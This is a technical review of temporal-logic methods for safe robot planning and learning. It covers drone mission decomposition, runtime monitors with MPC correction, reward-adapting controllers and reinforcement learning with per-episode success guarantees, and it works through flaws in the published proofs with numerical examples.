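The steps in each formula count from the start of its sub-task, and "always" lasts until the sub-task ends. For each row, a solver looks for the inputs with the smallest total size, Σ|u(t)|, that satisfy the mode's equations and the formula. Fiaz then joins the trajectories, each of which begins where the previous one stopped. This minimizes the total input size for each sub-task, but not necessarily for the whole mission.

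Splitting a mission saves time because the worst-case work grows as 2^(mT), where m is the number of binary variables per step and T is the number of steps. With m = 1, a 30-step problem has 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations, while three 10-step problems have 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 in total. The growth is still exponential, as Baras (2021) points out in *Trusted Autonomy*, but the problems are much smaller. Planning all six sub-tasks took 30.5 seconds, compared with about 9 minutes per drone for the undivided problem. In an inspection mission elsewhere in the thesis, each of 16 sub-tasks took 0.3 to 3.1 seconds to plan, while the undivided problem took 7.2 minutes.

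Fiaz calls this real-time planning, which is true only if the drone plans before takeoff. The model runs at 5 steps per second, so the 24 steps of flight last less than 5 seconds. If the drone stopped at C to plan its flight to the object, it would hover for 10.3 seconds, or more than 50 steps, and miss the 10-step limit.

### Adding up the deadlines

*Fast, Composable Rescue Mission Planning for UAVs using Metric Temporal Logic* (Fiaz and Baras, 2019) states that its method keeps the drones safe at all times and guarantees completion in finite time. There is a sound argument for this, but it requires more than a time limit for each sub-task.

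Let Sₖ be the set of states from which sub-task k may start, where a state includes the drone's velocity. Suppose that from every state in Sₖ the controller finishes sub-task k within Tₖ steps, without colliding, and ends in a state in Sₖ₊₁. A drone that starts in S₁ then reaches S₂ by step T₁, S₃ by step T₁ + T₂, and so on, completing all M sub-tasks by step T₁ + … + T_M. If this sum is no greater than the mission's deadline, the mission ends on time.

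Fiaz's theorem includes the condition on the sum but not the starting sets. According to the theorem, an MITL mission can be split into finitely many sub-tasks that together imply the mission, provided that their time limits add up to no more than the mission's limit. This is always true, because a mission is a one-part decomposition of itself, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular split works. The sub-task formulas also have to apply one after another, because no trace can satisfy both "always at A" and "eventually at C" from the same starting step.

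Upper time limits alone cannot enforce a window that opens late. A drone can meet all of its limits and still reach C at step 20, too early for a task that requires a visit between steps 32 and 42. This problem does not arise in the thesis's missions because all their windows open at step 0.

For the proof, Fiaz cites *Decomposition of Finite LTL Specifications for Efficient Multi-Agent Planning* (Schillinger, Bürger and Dimarogonas, 2016) and, for continuous time, a simulation in UPPAAL, a tool for timed automata. Simulating examples cannot prove a theorem about all formulas. Schillinger and colleagues work with untimed LTL and want to assign parts of a mission to robots that needn't coordinate, so they accept a decomposition only if its parts satisfy the mission when completed in every possible order. The rescue fails this test because a drone can't deliver an object before picking it up.

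Their work explains why Fiaz repeats the obstacle clause in every Steer sub-task. In one of their examples, a robot must visit a, visit b, and have c true whenever b is. "Visit a" alone is not a valid part, because the robot could pass through b while c is false on its way to a.

A sub-task may not end in the starting set of the next, because Fiaz's program fixes the area where the drone must end up but not its speed there. The program also minimises control effort, so nothing in it favours braking before the sub-task is over. Suppose a drone arrives at 1.5 metres per second, the speed Fiaz gives for Steer, with a wall 1 metre ahead. If it can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second, it needs 1.125 metres to stop, so the next program has no solution.

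If the solver finds a plan for every sub-task before take-off, this problem has not occurred, and the joined trajectory proves that the planned flight is correct in the model. The proof covers only one starting state per sub-task, so it does not apply when wind pushes the drone off course and the next sub-task starts from a different state.

The sub-tasks also have to describe the mission correctly. No flight can satisfy the mission formula, because it requires the drone to be at grasping height over the object at every step from 0 to T₂, and the drone starts elsewhere. The sub-tasks fix this error, but their "pick it up" formula covers only the drone's position, and Fiaz assumes that the gripper works as soon as it touches the object. If the object slips, the drone can satisfy all six formulas without delivering it. *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task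 Plan Executions* proposes monitoring such assumptions during the flight, because a robot can fail its task unnoticed when they are false. Here, adding a condition such as "object held" to the formula would be enough, provided a sensor could detect it.

### Keeping the drones apart

In the rescue, each drone must avoid any other drone within 2 metres. Planning several seconds ahead under this rule requires the other drones' future positions, and Fiaz doesn't explain how the planner gets them. At the window, the drone that reaches C first and is closest to the opening goes through, while the others hover. This priority rule isn't part of the formulas, and there is no proven limit on the wait.

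Fiaz tests the limit by adding drones one at a time. Six drones complete the mission, but the seventh can't reach its object within 10 steps of arriving at C. This could happen if, for example, the flight from C takes 5 steps and the drones enter the window one step apart, so that the sixth arrives at step 10 and the seventh at step 11.

Fiaz suggests a longer limit or a second entrance. Carrying unused time over to later sub-tasks might also work. The limits allow 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 steps to reach the object, but take-off used only 2 of its 5 steps in every reported flight. Carrying over the other 3 would give the drone at least 13 steps for the last leg, with the same overall deadline.

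A 2-metre radius is also too small at some speeds. Two drones that approach head-on at 1.5 m/s each and brake at *a* m/s² need 1.5²/*a* = 2.25/*a* metres between them to stop. The radius is sufficient only if *a* is at least 1.125 and both drones brake immediately. A proof of collision avoidance would have to include such a condition.

### The two monitors

The model monitor checks the sequence of flight modes. For one mission, Fiaz gives the planned sequence as Take off, Hover, Steer, Hover, Ascend, Hover, Steer, Hover, Descend, Hover, Land. (Ascend and Descend are additional modes in the later chapters.) In Fiaz's example of a fault, a broken propeller or sensor produces Take off, Hover, Ascend, Descend. The monitor reports an error at the jump from Ascend to Descend because the drone should hover in between. The drone then receives the command to land.

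A strict comparison with the plan would have found the fault one change earlier, because the plan has Steer, not Ascend, after the first Hover. Fiaz's monitor has only two states, good and bad, and compares the current mode with the previous one without tracking how far the drone has got in the plan. The plan includes changes from Hover to Ascend and from Ascend to Hover, so a drone that alternated between these two modes and kept climbing would raise no alarm. A counter for the position in the sequence would fix this.

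Landing is a reasonable default, but it is not always safe. A quadrotor with a broken propeller may not be able to land under control, and neither of the simulations with monitoring includes a fault of this kind. The method also does not check what is below the quadrotor. Landing early abandons the mission, so the deadline guarantee no longer applies.

The safety monitor follows the current sub-task, and Fiaz builds it the way Lin builds sub-task monitors. It turns red only after the drone has hit an obstacle or run out of time, when it is too late for a correction. As in Lin and Baras's method, a forecast of the rest of the flight gives a warning early enough to correct course.

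### When correction starts

Fiaz compares the forecast with the reference in two respects. The time deviation has a lower threshold, called the triggering tolerance, and an upper one, the maximum tolerance. The space deviation is simply yes or no. The thesis lists six conditions, which fit into a smaller table:

| Forecast time deviation | No space deviation | Space deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the lower threshold | no correction | no correction |
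| Between the thresholds | no correction | correction |
| Above the upper threshold | correction | correction |

The top right entry is the weak point, because a drone that is on schedule but off course gets no correction, even if it is forecast to hit a wall. Fiaz argues that a drone that leaves its path has further to fly and so will probably also be late. The delay is often too small to notice. If a drone flies a 5-metre leg and ends up 1 metre to the side, its path is only 0.1 metres longer. At half a metre per second, that adds 0.2 seconds, less than half of one step in the simulations below.

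Fiaz justifies the yes-or-no measure by saying that MTL works with true and false statements, while STL works with distances. But the controller could measure distance with either logic, because it already has the forecast and reference positions as coordinates. It could subtract one from the other and start a correction when the gap reaches, say, 0.3 metres.

The correction solves the MPC problem of Lin and Baras, again without obstacles, acceleration limits or the other drones. The drone applies only the first input of the solution, then returns to its stored inputs unless the next forecast triggers another correction. The first input typically pushes the drone towards the reference, and the later ones would slow it down. Without them, the drone may drift past the reference, creating a new error on the other side.

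### One drone, seven sub-tasks

In the first simulation with monitors and correction, a drone must visit A by step 15, B by step 25, C by step 35 and D by step 45, and return to the safe area by step 60. The space measures 19 × 19 × 3 metres and has walls and window openings. Fiaz adds white noise to the model during the flight and sets the time thresholds to 4 and 8. The two right-hand columns below are derived from the reported times and limits.

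| Leg | Limit | Steps without "safe learning" | Steps with it | Finished at step | Sum of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| To A | 10 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| To B | 10 | 5 | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| To C | 10 | 5 | 6 | 24 | 35 |
| To D | 10 | 5 | 6 | 30 | 45 |
| Back to safe area | 10 | 7 | 9 | 39 | 55 |
| Landing | 5 | 2 | 2 | 41 | 60 |

The sums match the mission's deadlines exactly, so the available time is split correctly. MPC started 4 times and was active for 8 steps in all.

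The two columns of flight times are hard to compare because Fiaz doesn't state whether the flight without "safe learning" had noise. If it did, the drone met every limit without correction, and sooner than with it. More likely, that flight was the undisturbed reference, in which case no run shows the effect of noise without correction.

The thresholds are also too loose to keep the drone within its time limits. The planned flight to A takes 7 of the 10 steps allowed. If the thresholds count steps, a forecast delay of 4 triggers nothing, even though the drone would then arrive at step 11 of that leg. It may still reach A before the mission's deadline because it saved time at take-off, but the safety monitor for the leg would turn red.

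On average, planning took about 4.7 seconds per sub-task, a forecast 0.95 seconds and an MPC solution 0.78 seconds. The simulation runs at 2 steps per second. If the 0.95 seconds is for a single forecast, each forecast takes almost two steps, which is too slow for a drone that needs a new one at every step.

### Sixteen drones

In the other simulation, sixteen drones fly at the same time from the safe area, each through its own window, to a 5 × 5 metre area A in the centre, then back. Each has 20 steps to get there and 30 to return. Fiaz limits the speed to 0.5 metres per second, reduces the radius for avoiding other drones to 0.5 metres, and tightens the thresholds to 1 and 4, because the single drone could stray far from its path before MPC started. Eight randomly chosen drones have noise added to their velocities. In the table, each arrow points from the time without "safe learning" to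 the time with it.

| Drone | Noise | Steps to A (limit 20) | Steps back (limit 30) | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 15 → 16 | 22 → 24 | 3 |
| 2 | yes | 12 → 12 | 12 → 13 | 1 |
| 3 | no | 12 → 12 | 12 → 13 | 1 |
| 4 | no | 18 → 19 | 24 → 26 | 3 |
| 5 | yes | 15 → 17 | 12 → 13 | 3 |
| 6 | no | 13 → 14 | 24 → 26 | 3 |
| 7 | yes | 13 → 13 | 15 → 17 | 2 |
| 8 | yes | 18 → 18 | 22 → 25 | 3 |
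| 9 | no | 16 → 16 | 18 → 19 | 1 |
| 10 | yes | 13 → 15 | 20 → 22 | 4 |
| 11 | yes | 15 → 16 | 21 → 24 | 4 |
| 12 | yes | 18 → 18 | 23 → 24 | 1 |
| 13 | no | 16 → 19 | 26 → 27 | 4 |
| 14 | no | 13 → 13 | 13 → 14 | 1 |
| 15 | no | 12 → 12 | 12 → 13 | 1 |
| 16 | yes | 19 → 20 | 15 → 18 | 4 |

Every drone met its time limits, and Fiaz reports no collisions. Drone 16 reached A at the last permitted step. Fiaz reports corrections in detail only for drone 11, where MPC was activated 6 times and was active for 9 of 40 flight steps. Fiaz calls the 6 activations a significant increase over the single drone's 4, but MPC was active for a similar share of the single drone's flight, at 8 of 41 steps.

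Every drone without noise lost time, 2.1 steps on average, compared with 2.8 for the drones with noise. This is puzzling because, with exact stored inputs and no disturbance, they should have followed their references exactly and lost none. Perhaps they made way for drones that had drifted, but the correction described in the thesis contains no rule for doing so. Whatever slowed them down may also be what prevented collisions, so the simulation can't show that the described method is enough to keep the drones apart.

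Computation time is a greater obstacle here than with one drone. On average, a forecast took 2.1 seconds and an MPC solution took 3.5 seconds. In those 5.6 seconds, a drone flying at full speed covers 2.8 metres, more than five times the radius within which it is supposed to avoid other drones.

### What "safe learning" means here

Fiaz calls monitoring and correction together "safe learning". The drones adapt a plan during the flight, but this isn't reinforcement learning, because they receive no reward and have no policy that improves with experience. After a correction, a drone returns to its stored inputs, and it would start a repeat of the mission with the same plan. Fiaz leaves a comparison with correction by reinforcement learning to future work.

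The sum-of-deadlines argument could still apply to learned policies, because it doesn't depend on how each sub-task's controller was obtained. It requires a proof that, from every state in its starting set, each policy completes its sub-task within its time limit and ends in the next policy's starting set. A high average success rate in tests does not prove this, because one policy may finish in the states where the next one fails.

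A policy's guarantee can be probabilistic if it holds from every state in the policy's starting set. If each of seven policies succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from any such state, whatever happened before, the mission succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. If a policy keeps learning during the mission, its time limit and success probability must be established again after each change. *Multi-Agent Coordination from Specifications*, a Worcester Polytechnic Institute research page, describes policies that learn simple tasks and can be combined at run time without more training. Its requirements cover safety and reaching a target, so a timed mission would also need a proven time limit for each policy.

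Fiaz's monitors could check a learned policy with little change, because they use only the drone's modes and positions. In flight tests at the German Aerospace Center, Schirmer (2026) found that monitors built from specifications protected effectively against faulty machine-learning components. The correction is harder to transfer because it forecasts the flight from stored inputs and steers the drone back to a stored trajectory. A policy that chooses each action from the current state has neither. Forecasting would require running the policy on a model of the drone, and the correction would need another safe target.

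## A learner that changes its own reward when safety is at risk

An agent can correct itself by changing its reward. In *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy*, Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues (2021) propose a controller that does this whenever it predicts that its current behaviour will violate an STL specification. They call it metacognitive because one part monitors and adjusts what another part learns. By contrast, the correction in Fiaz's missions steers a drone that has drifted off course back to a stored plan, and Lin and Baras's robot switches to another sub-task without changing what it has learned.

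### Why one weighting is not enough

Suppose a warehouse robot receives the reward w₁ · v + w₂ · c, where v is its speed in metres per second and c is the clearance in metres left if it has to brake for an obstacle. The robot can see D metres ahead and brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs v²/8 metres to stop, and c = D − v²/8. The specification requires c to be at least 1. The reward is highest at v = 4 · w₁/w₂, whatever D is.

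| w₁ : w₂ | Best speed | Clearance in an open aisle (D = 10) | Clearance at a blind corner (D = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 8 m/s | 2 m | −2 m (collision) |
| 1.5 : 1 | 6 m/s | 5.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 : 1 | 4 m/s | 8 m | 4 m |

With weights of 2 : 1, the robot is safe in the aisle but unsafe at the corner. More training won't help, because 8 m/s earns the highest reward under these weights. Weights of 1.5 : 1 are safe in both places but slow the robot by a quarter in the aisle. A designer who knew about both places could make the weights depend on D, but Mustafa and colleagues argue that the weights should adapt during operation because designers can't foresee every circumstance, such as a change in road friction or an error in the model.

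### Two layers

The lower layer learns to control the system for a given reward and ignores the specification. It minimises the cost

J = ∫ (from t to ∞) e^(−γ(τ−t)) · [ (x − r)ᵀ Q (x − r) + uᵀ R u ] dτ

where x is the state, r the set-point (the state that the system should reach), u the control input and γ a discount rate. The diagonal matrices Q and R set the price of tracking errors and of control effort. The upper layer can change Q, R and r, which together form the parameter vector θ, within a range that the designer fixes in advance. When it foresees a violation, it chooses a new θ, and the lower layer computes the best policy for the new cost.

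The upper layer also checks that the system comes within ε of the set-point by the expected settling time tₛ, a liveness requirement written F[0,tₛ] (‖x − r‖ ≤ ε). Without this requirement, the upper layer could keep a car safe by choosing a reward that leaves it parked.

### A fitness function built from robustness

Let ξ(τ) be the smallest robustness value among all the requirements at time τ, if the system follows the best policy for θ. The fitness of the current state is

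f(x(t)) = ∫ (from t to ∞) e^(−a(τ−t)) · 2 ln(1 + 1/ξ(τ)) dτ

with a discount rate a. Fitness is meant to be infinite if any requirement fails. Low values are therefore good, although Mustafa and colleagues sometimes describe a drop in fitness as a sign of danger. For a = 1, a constant margin of 1 gives a fitness of 1.39, and a constant margin of 0.1 gives 4.80.

The integral combines the size of a margin with its duration, so a run with a brief near miss can score better than one that keeps a comfortable margin throughout. With a = 1, a constant margin of 0.5 gives 2.20, while a margin of 0.01 for the first tenth of a second and 1 from then on gives 2.13.

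Three of the underlying formulas need repair before the function works as intended.

| Part | Printed version | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined margin | −Σ ln(e^(−ρᵢ)), which is just the sum of the margins ρᵢ | Margins of −0.2 and 0.5 give 0.3, which hides a violation | −(1/η) ln Σ e^(−ηρᵢ) |
| Liveness | The margin ε − ‖x − r‖ at the present moment | A car that has just received a new set-point fails at once | The largest margin up to the deadline tₛ |
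| Successive states | f(now) = cost in between + f(later) | For a system at rest, f(now) equals f(later), but the cost in between is positive | Multiply f(later) by e^(−aT), where T is the time between the states |

Mustafa and colleagues want a smooth lower bound on the smallest margin. *Control Barrier Functions for Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) gives the standard bound, which is the repaired formula with η = 1. This bound can be too cautious. For margins of 0.5 and 0.8 it gives −0.05, a false alarm, since both margins are positive. *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2020) includes the sharpness parameter η. With η = 10, the same margins give 0.495, close to the true minimum of 0.5.

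### When the upper layer intervenes

The controller has no equations of motion from which to compute f, so it estimates f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every state. It trains the model on pairs of successive states, whose fitness values should differ, apart from the discount, by the cost accumulated between them. Mustafa and colleagues also allow the estimate to depend on information such as road curvature or traffic, so that experience carries over to similar situations.

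The upper layer changes the reward when two conditions hold:

1. The prediction error of the learned fitness, which the paper calls the surprise signal, exceeds a threshold β when added up over a time window Δ.
2. The fitness function learned after the change differs by more than a threshold ϖ from every function in a library of known safe ones. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions.

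The second condition prevents interventions after harmless changes, such as a new road surface that leaves wide margins.

The surprise signal, however, has the wrong sign for detecting danger. It is the estimated fitness now, minus the estimated fitness later, minus the observed cost. If a car drifts unexpectedly towards the edge of its lane, the two subtracted terms are larger than predicted, so the signal becomes negative and can't exceed a positive threshold. Using its absolute value would fix this. Like the absolute value, the divergence doesn't distinguish better from worse, so a situation much safer than anything in the library also counts as unfamiliar. A direct upper limit on fitness, which Mustafa and colleagues suggest for cases without a library, avoids that problem.

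### Searching for a new reward

The upper layer looks for a θ that is close to the old value θ* and makes the system safe again. Each candidate receives the score

H(θ) = ‖θ − θ*‖ + ln(1 + 1/(ϖ − D(θ)))

where D(θ) is the divergence from the nearest safe fitness function. The second term grows without limit as D rises towards ϖ, so low scores are good. The search algorithm in the paper looks for high scores, and a programmer would have to give it −H. The program must also reject every candidate with D ≥ ϖ outright. If D exceeds ϖ by 2, for example, the second term is ln 0.5 = −0.69, which is better than any safe candidate can achieve.

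Mustafa and colleagues search for θ using SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimisation that Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used to tune a quadrotor's controller in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. A second Gaussian process predicts the score of every θ, with a confidence interval. In each round, the algorithm keeps only candidates whose lower bound is above a safety threshold. If the threshold is 0, it keeps a candidate with an interval from 1 to 5 but excludes one with an interval from −1 to 9, even though the second has a higher predicted score. Among the remaining candidates, it considers those that might be best and those that might show further candidates to be safe, then tries the one with the widest interval.

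SafeOpt needs a safe starting point. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a controller that performs poorly but is safe. After a dangerous change, the current θ* can't be the starting point because the monitor has just rejected it, and Mustafa and colleagues don't say where else to get one. A designer could store a cautious setting, like the 1 : 1 weights of the warehouse robot, but it would have to remain safe after changes that nobody foresaw.

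The safety of the search itself also depends on an assumption. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) restates the theorem that SafeOpt is safe with high probability if a certain norm of the unknown function is below a known bound. Roughly, this norm measures how sharply the function varies. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that a bound that is too low can easily lead to violations, while one that is too high can leave the search stuck. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that, in practice, nobody can currently ensure the safety of algorithms that depend on this bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm, but Mustafa and colleagues' method predates it.

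### Many candidates from one recording

Each new θ needs its own optimal policy. The lower layer finds these policies by off-policy learning, learning about one policy from data collected under another. The system first runs under a fixed stabilising policy with added noise while the controller records the states and inputs.

The algorithm can reuse the recording when the reward changes because the car's dynamics don't depend on the reward. If the car was 0.5 metres off its set-point with a steering input of 0.1, the penalty on these two quantities is 10 × 0.5² + 2 × 0.1² = 2.52 under weights of 10 and 2, and 24.04 under weights of 96.11 and 1. The algorithm also corrects for the difference between the recorded input and the one the candidate policy would have chosen. It fits a value function and an improved policy to the data by least squares, and repeats this until the value function stops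 changing.

The convergence theorem requires at least l₁ + m · l₂ measurements, where l₁ is the number of terms in the value function, m the number of inputs and l₂ the number of terms in the policy for each input. For a car with four error variables, a quadratic value function has 10 terms and a linear steering rule has 4, so at least 14 measurements are needed. Fourteen may not be enough, although the proof treats that number as sufficient, because measurements of a car driving straight ahead contain no information about steering. The added noise must therefore make the measurements varied enough.

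Finding the best policy for a θ doesn't show whether that policy is safe. Mustafa and colleagues propose using one sufficiently varied recording to reconstruct how the system would move under any candidate, including unsafe ones. In the next remark, however, they write that evaluating a candidate requires a closed-loop experiment, in which the candidate controls the system. If the reconstruction works, an ordinary search is enough, because a bad candidate never controls the car. Otherwise, each candidate has to control the car to be evaluated, and the weaknesses of SafeOpt matter. The standard theorem behind the reconstruction covers linear systems. The simulated car is linear, but the paper states its method for nonlinear systems, which the theorem doesn't cover.

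### The lane change

The simulated car weighs 1,300 kilograms and changes lanes at 16 m/s. Its state is its lateral position y, heading, slip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it moves) and rate of turn. The only input is the steering angle. The specification is G(|y − r| < 1), where r is 1 metre for the first 4 seconds and 3 metres afterwards. In two of the three runs, the dynamics change at 4 seconds.

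| Dynamics after 4 s | Weights on the four state errors | Weight on steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | Changes lane |
| Changed | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | Wavers and leaves the lane |
| Changed | 96.11, 1.2, 1, 1.5 | 1 | Changes lane |

The adaptation raises the weight on lateral position from 5 times the weight on steering effort to 96 times. The other three weights fall from 5 times the steering-effort weight to between 1 and 1.5 times.

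Mustafa and colleagues report that the adapted car violates no constraint, but no car could satisfy the formula. It requires y to be below 2 metres until the 4-second mark and above 2 metres from then on, so the car would have to jump. The fitness at that moment is infinite for every θ. A usable specification would give the car time to cross. For a ten-second run, it could be

G[0,4] (0 < y < 2) ∧ G[0,10] (0 < y < 4) ∧ G[7,10] (2 < y < 4)

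The change of circumstance is also hard to interpret. The equations represent it with Δv, apparently a change in speed, but the paper does not give its value. At 16 m/s, the slip angle decays at a rate of 8.75 per second, ignoring the coupling to the car's rotation. Driving 1 m/s faster should lower this rate to 8.24, but the printed equations raise it to 148.75 because they divide by the change in speed instead of the new speed. If the simulation used these equations, the change it modelled was not just an increase in speed.

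The fitness function was learned offline, so the test doesn't show that the controller can relearn it on the road after an unforeseen change. Mustafa and colleagues also don't report how long the search took or how many candidates it tried, and they don't test the new weights on the original dynamics. If those weights work there too, the car could have used them from the start without needing an upper layer.

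### What the feasibility result assumes

According to the main theorem, some policy can satisfy all the requirements from some set of starting states if and only if the fitness is finite on some set. Apart from borderline cases, the current policy does satisfy the requirements if its fitness is finite. The converse fails because the fitness describes only the best policy for the current θ. At the blind corner, the warehouse robot's best policy under weights of 2:1 leads to a collision, so its fitness is infinite, even though driving at 4 m/s would satisfy the specification. The controller also can't test whether the fitness is finite by checking its own estimate, because a Gaussian process always predicts a finite number.

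A finite cost J does not imply liveness when the cost is discounted, although a supporting lemma claims it does. A car that stays 1 metre from its set-point forever, without steering, has a finite cost of q/γ, where q is the weight on lateral position. The upper layer therefore has to check liveness separately.

Mustafa and colleagues assume that in every circumstance at least one θ has an optimal policy that meets all the requirements. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, and the assumption can fail for physical reasons. A car at 16 m/s on a curve with a radius of 50 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 5.1 m/s², and an icy road may provide only 1 m/s². At that speed, no weighting of steering errors will keep the car on the road. Lowering the target speed to about 7 m/s would, but only if the car slows down before the curve.

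The method needs no equations of motion, but it needs a policy that keeps the system stable while the controller collects data. Data recorded before the dynamics changed describe the old system, so this policy must also work after the change. In the lane-change simulation, the original policy would not have been suitable because it drove the car out of its lane.

Mustafa and colleagues also specify no fallback for the time between detecting danger and finishing the search. At 16 m/s, a heading error of one degree moves the car sideways at 0.28 metres per second, which uses up a 1-metre margin in 3.6 seconds. In that time the controller would have to accumulate enough surprise, learn the new fitness function, record new data and find a new θ. Trying five candidates for two seconds each would alone take 10 seconds. A backup controller that replaces unsafe actions could keep the car in its lane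 during the search. Safety would then depend on the backup controller, and the new reward would restore performance.

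## Meeting a timed task in every training episode

Most of the learners described so far may violate their specification any number of times during training, because their guarantees hold only after convergence. That is unacceptable for a delivery drone that learns while in service, since its customers expect their parcels from the first day. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, therefore make the timed task a constraint on training. In every episode, including the first, the agent's probability of completing the task must be at least a threshold that the designer chooses, such as 0.7. The reward is separate from the timed task. In their simulations, a drone has to pick up and deliver parcels, and it earns reward by flying over areas worth monitoring.

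A minimum probability of success applies to each episode and does not cap the total number of failures. If the minimum is 0.7, a training run of 400,000 episodes may include about 120,000 failed deliveries.

### A lower bound on success

Like the timed Q-learners described earlier, the agent learns over states that combine its cell, the automaton state and the time step. The time step matters because the drone can collect reward with 50 steps left, but may have to fly straight to the delivery point with 5 left.

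The automaton does not record the separate deadlines within the task. Aksaray and colleagues use a temporally relaxed formula, which lets one part of the task run late if other parts make up the time and the whole task still fits into the episode. For example, a drone with 20 steps to reach the pick-up point may take 25 if it makes up the 5 steps later. The guarantee covers this relaxed task, not the formula as written. Leaving out the deadlines keeps the automaton small. The drone simulation has 154 combinations of cell and automaton state, regardless of the length of the time windows. Including time gives 154 × 62 = 9,548 triples for an episode of 62 steps.

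A guarantee for the first episode requires some prior knowledge of how the agent moves. Here the designer must know which next states are possible after each action and which of them occur with probability at least 1 − ε, but not the exact probabilities. For a robot on a grid, it is enough to know that each move reaches the intended cell at least 90 per cent of the time (ε = 0.1) and otherwise ends in one of the neighbouring cells.

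The distance d of a triple is the smallest number of such likely transitions that completes the task. A "go-to" policy always picks the action that should reduce d by one. Aksaray and colleagues also assume that no transition can raise d by more than one, so each slip costs at most two steps, the one that went wrong and the one that undoes it. An agent with k steps left can then afford m = ⌊(k − d)/2⌋ slips, and under the go-to policy

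P(success) ≥ Σ (from i = 0 to m) C(k, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(k−i)

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k steps go wrong.

Suppose a robot in a long corridor is six cells from its charger. Each move takes it one cell in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and one cell in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. If it waits, it always stays where it is.

| Steps left | Slips it can afford | Lower bound | Actual chance |
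|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.478 | 0.531 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.818 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.930 | 0.935 |

With eight steps, for example, the bound is 0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ = 0.813. The bound is lower with seven steps than with six because the formula counts slips over all the remaining steps, even those after the robot has arrived. With seven steps, it therefore requires seven moves without a slip, although six are enough.

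The bound is only as accurate as the value assumed for ε. If the robot actually slips 20 per cent of the time, its chance of reaching the charger in 8 steps is 0.51.

### Removing actions, and a gap in the proof

Before training, the algorithm checks every action for every triple. It computes the bound from the worst state the action could lead to, with one fewer step left, and removes the action if the bound is below the threshold. During training, the agent runs ordinary Q-learning on the actions that remain. If none remain for a triple, the agent follows the go-to policy.

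For example, when the corridor robot has 8 steps left and the threshold is 0.8, waiting would leave it six cells away with 7 steps left, where the bound is only 0.478. If it moved towards the charger and slipped, it would be seven cells away with 7 steps left, where the bound is also 0.478. Both bounds are below the threshold, so the algorithm removes every action and the robot follows the go-to policy.

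According to the theorem, each episode succeeds with at least the chosen probability if the bound is at least that high in every state where an episode can start. The corridor robot starts with a bound of 0.813, so the theorem guarantees a success probability of at least 0.8 in each episode.

The robot can still fall short, because it may go back to collecting reward whenever its moves have succeeded. Suppose it earns reward for each step it waits in the cell next to the charger. After five clean moves it is in that cell with 3 steps left. Waiting would leave it one cell away with 2 steps left, where the bound is 0.9² = 0.81, so the rule allows it and the robot waits. With 2 steps left, the rule removes the move to the charger, because a slip would leave too little time to reach it, but still allows waiting. The robot waits again and has a single attempt left, which succeeds with probability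 0.9. If it had headed for the charger with 3 steps left, its chance of reaching it in time would have been 0.981.

The whole episode can succeed in two ways:

- Five clean moves, two waits and a successful last move: 0.9⁵ × 0.9 = 0.531.
- One slip among the first five moves and no other: 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ = 0.239.

Together they give 0.77, which is below the promised 0.8. The proof fails because it sorts runs by when the agent last had a free choice and applies the bound to each group, even though a run's group depends on its later slips. Here, the runs with no free choice are exactly those that slipped early, and only 58 per cent of them succeed.

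Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows*, close this gap, although they don't present their change as a correction. (This Lin is not the author of the thesis discussed earlier.) In their basic algorithm, an agent that switches to the go-to policy must follow it until the task succeeds or fails. The chance of success is at least the threshold when the agent switches, and the agent can't lower it afterwards. The corridor robot would go straight to its charger and succeed with probability 0.818.

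They also replace the formula with a calculation that works backwards from the last step. The designer supplies a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability, and the algorithm assumes the worst probabilities within these limits for each action. Suppose an action reaches its intended state with probability between 0.9 and 1, but could instead leave the agent in place or push it back. If the probability of success is at least 0.9 from the intended state, 0.8 from the current one and 0.3 after a push back, the worst case assigns the remaining 0.1 to the push, and the action succeeds with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. This method keeps the original deadlines and can handle "always stay in this region", which Aksaray and colleagues' method can't, because an agent that has left the region has no finite distance to success.

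Committing to the go-to policy reduces the robot's reward. In a 6 × 6 grid with a probability threshold of 0.9, the robot switched to this policy at step 4 and never reached the most rewarding cells. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues split the 35-step episode at the deadlines of its four sub-tasks and require a probability of 0.9^(1/4) ≈ 0.974 for each part. The robot can then explore again at the start of each part. This is a probabilistic version of the chain of starting sets that the drone missions needed.

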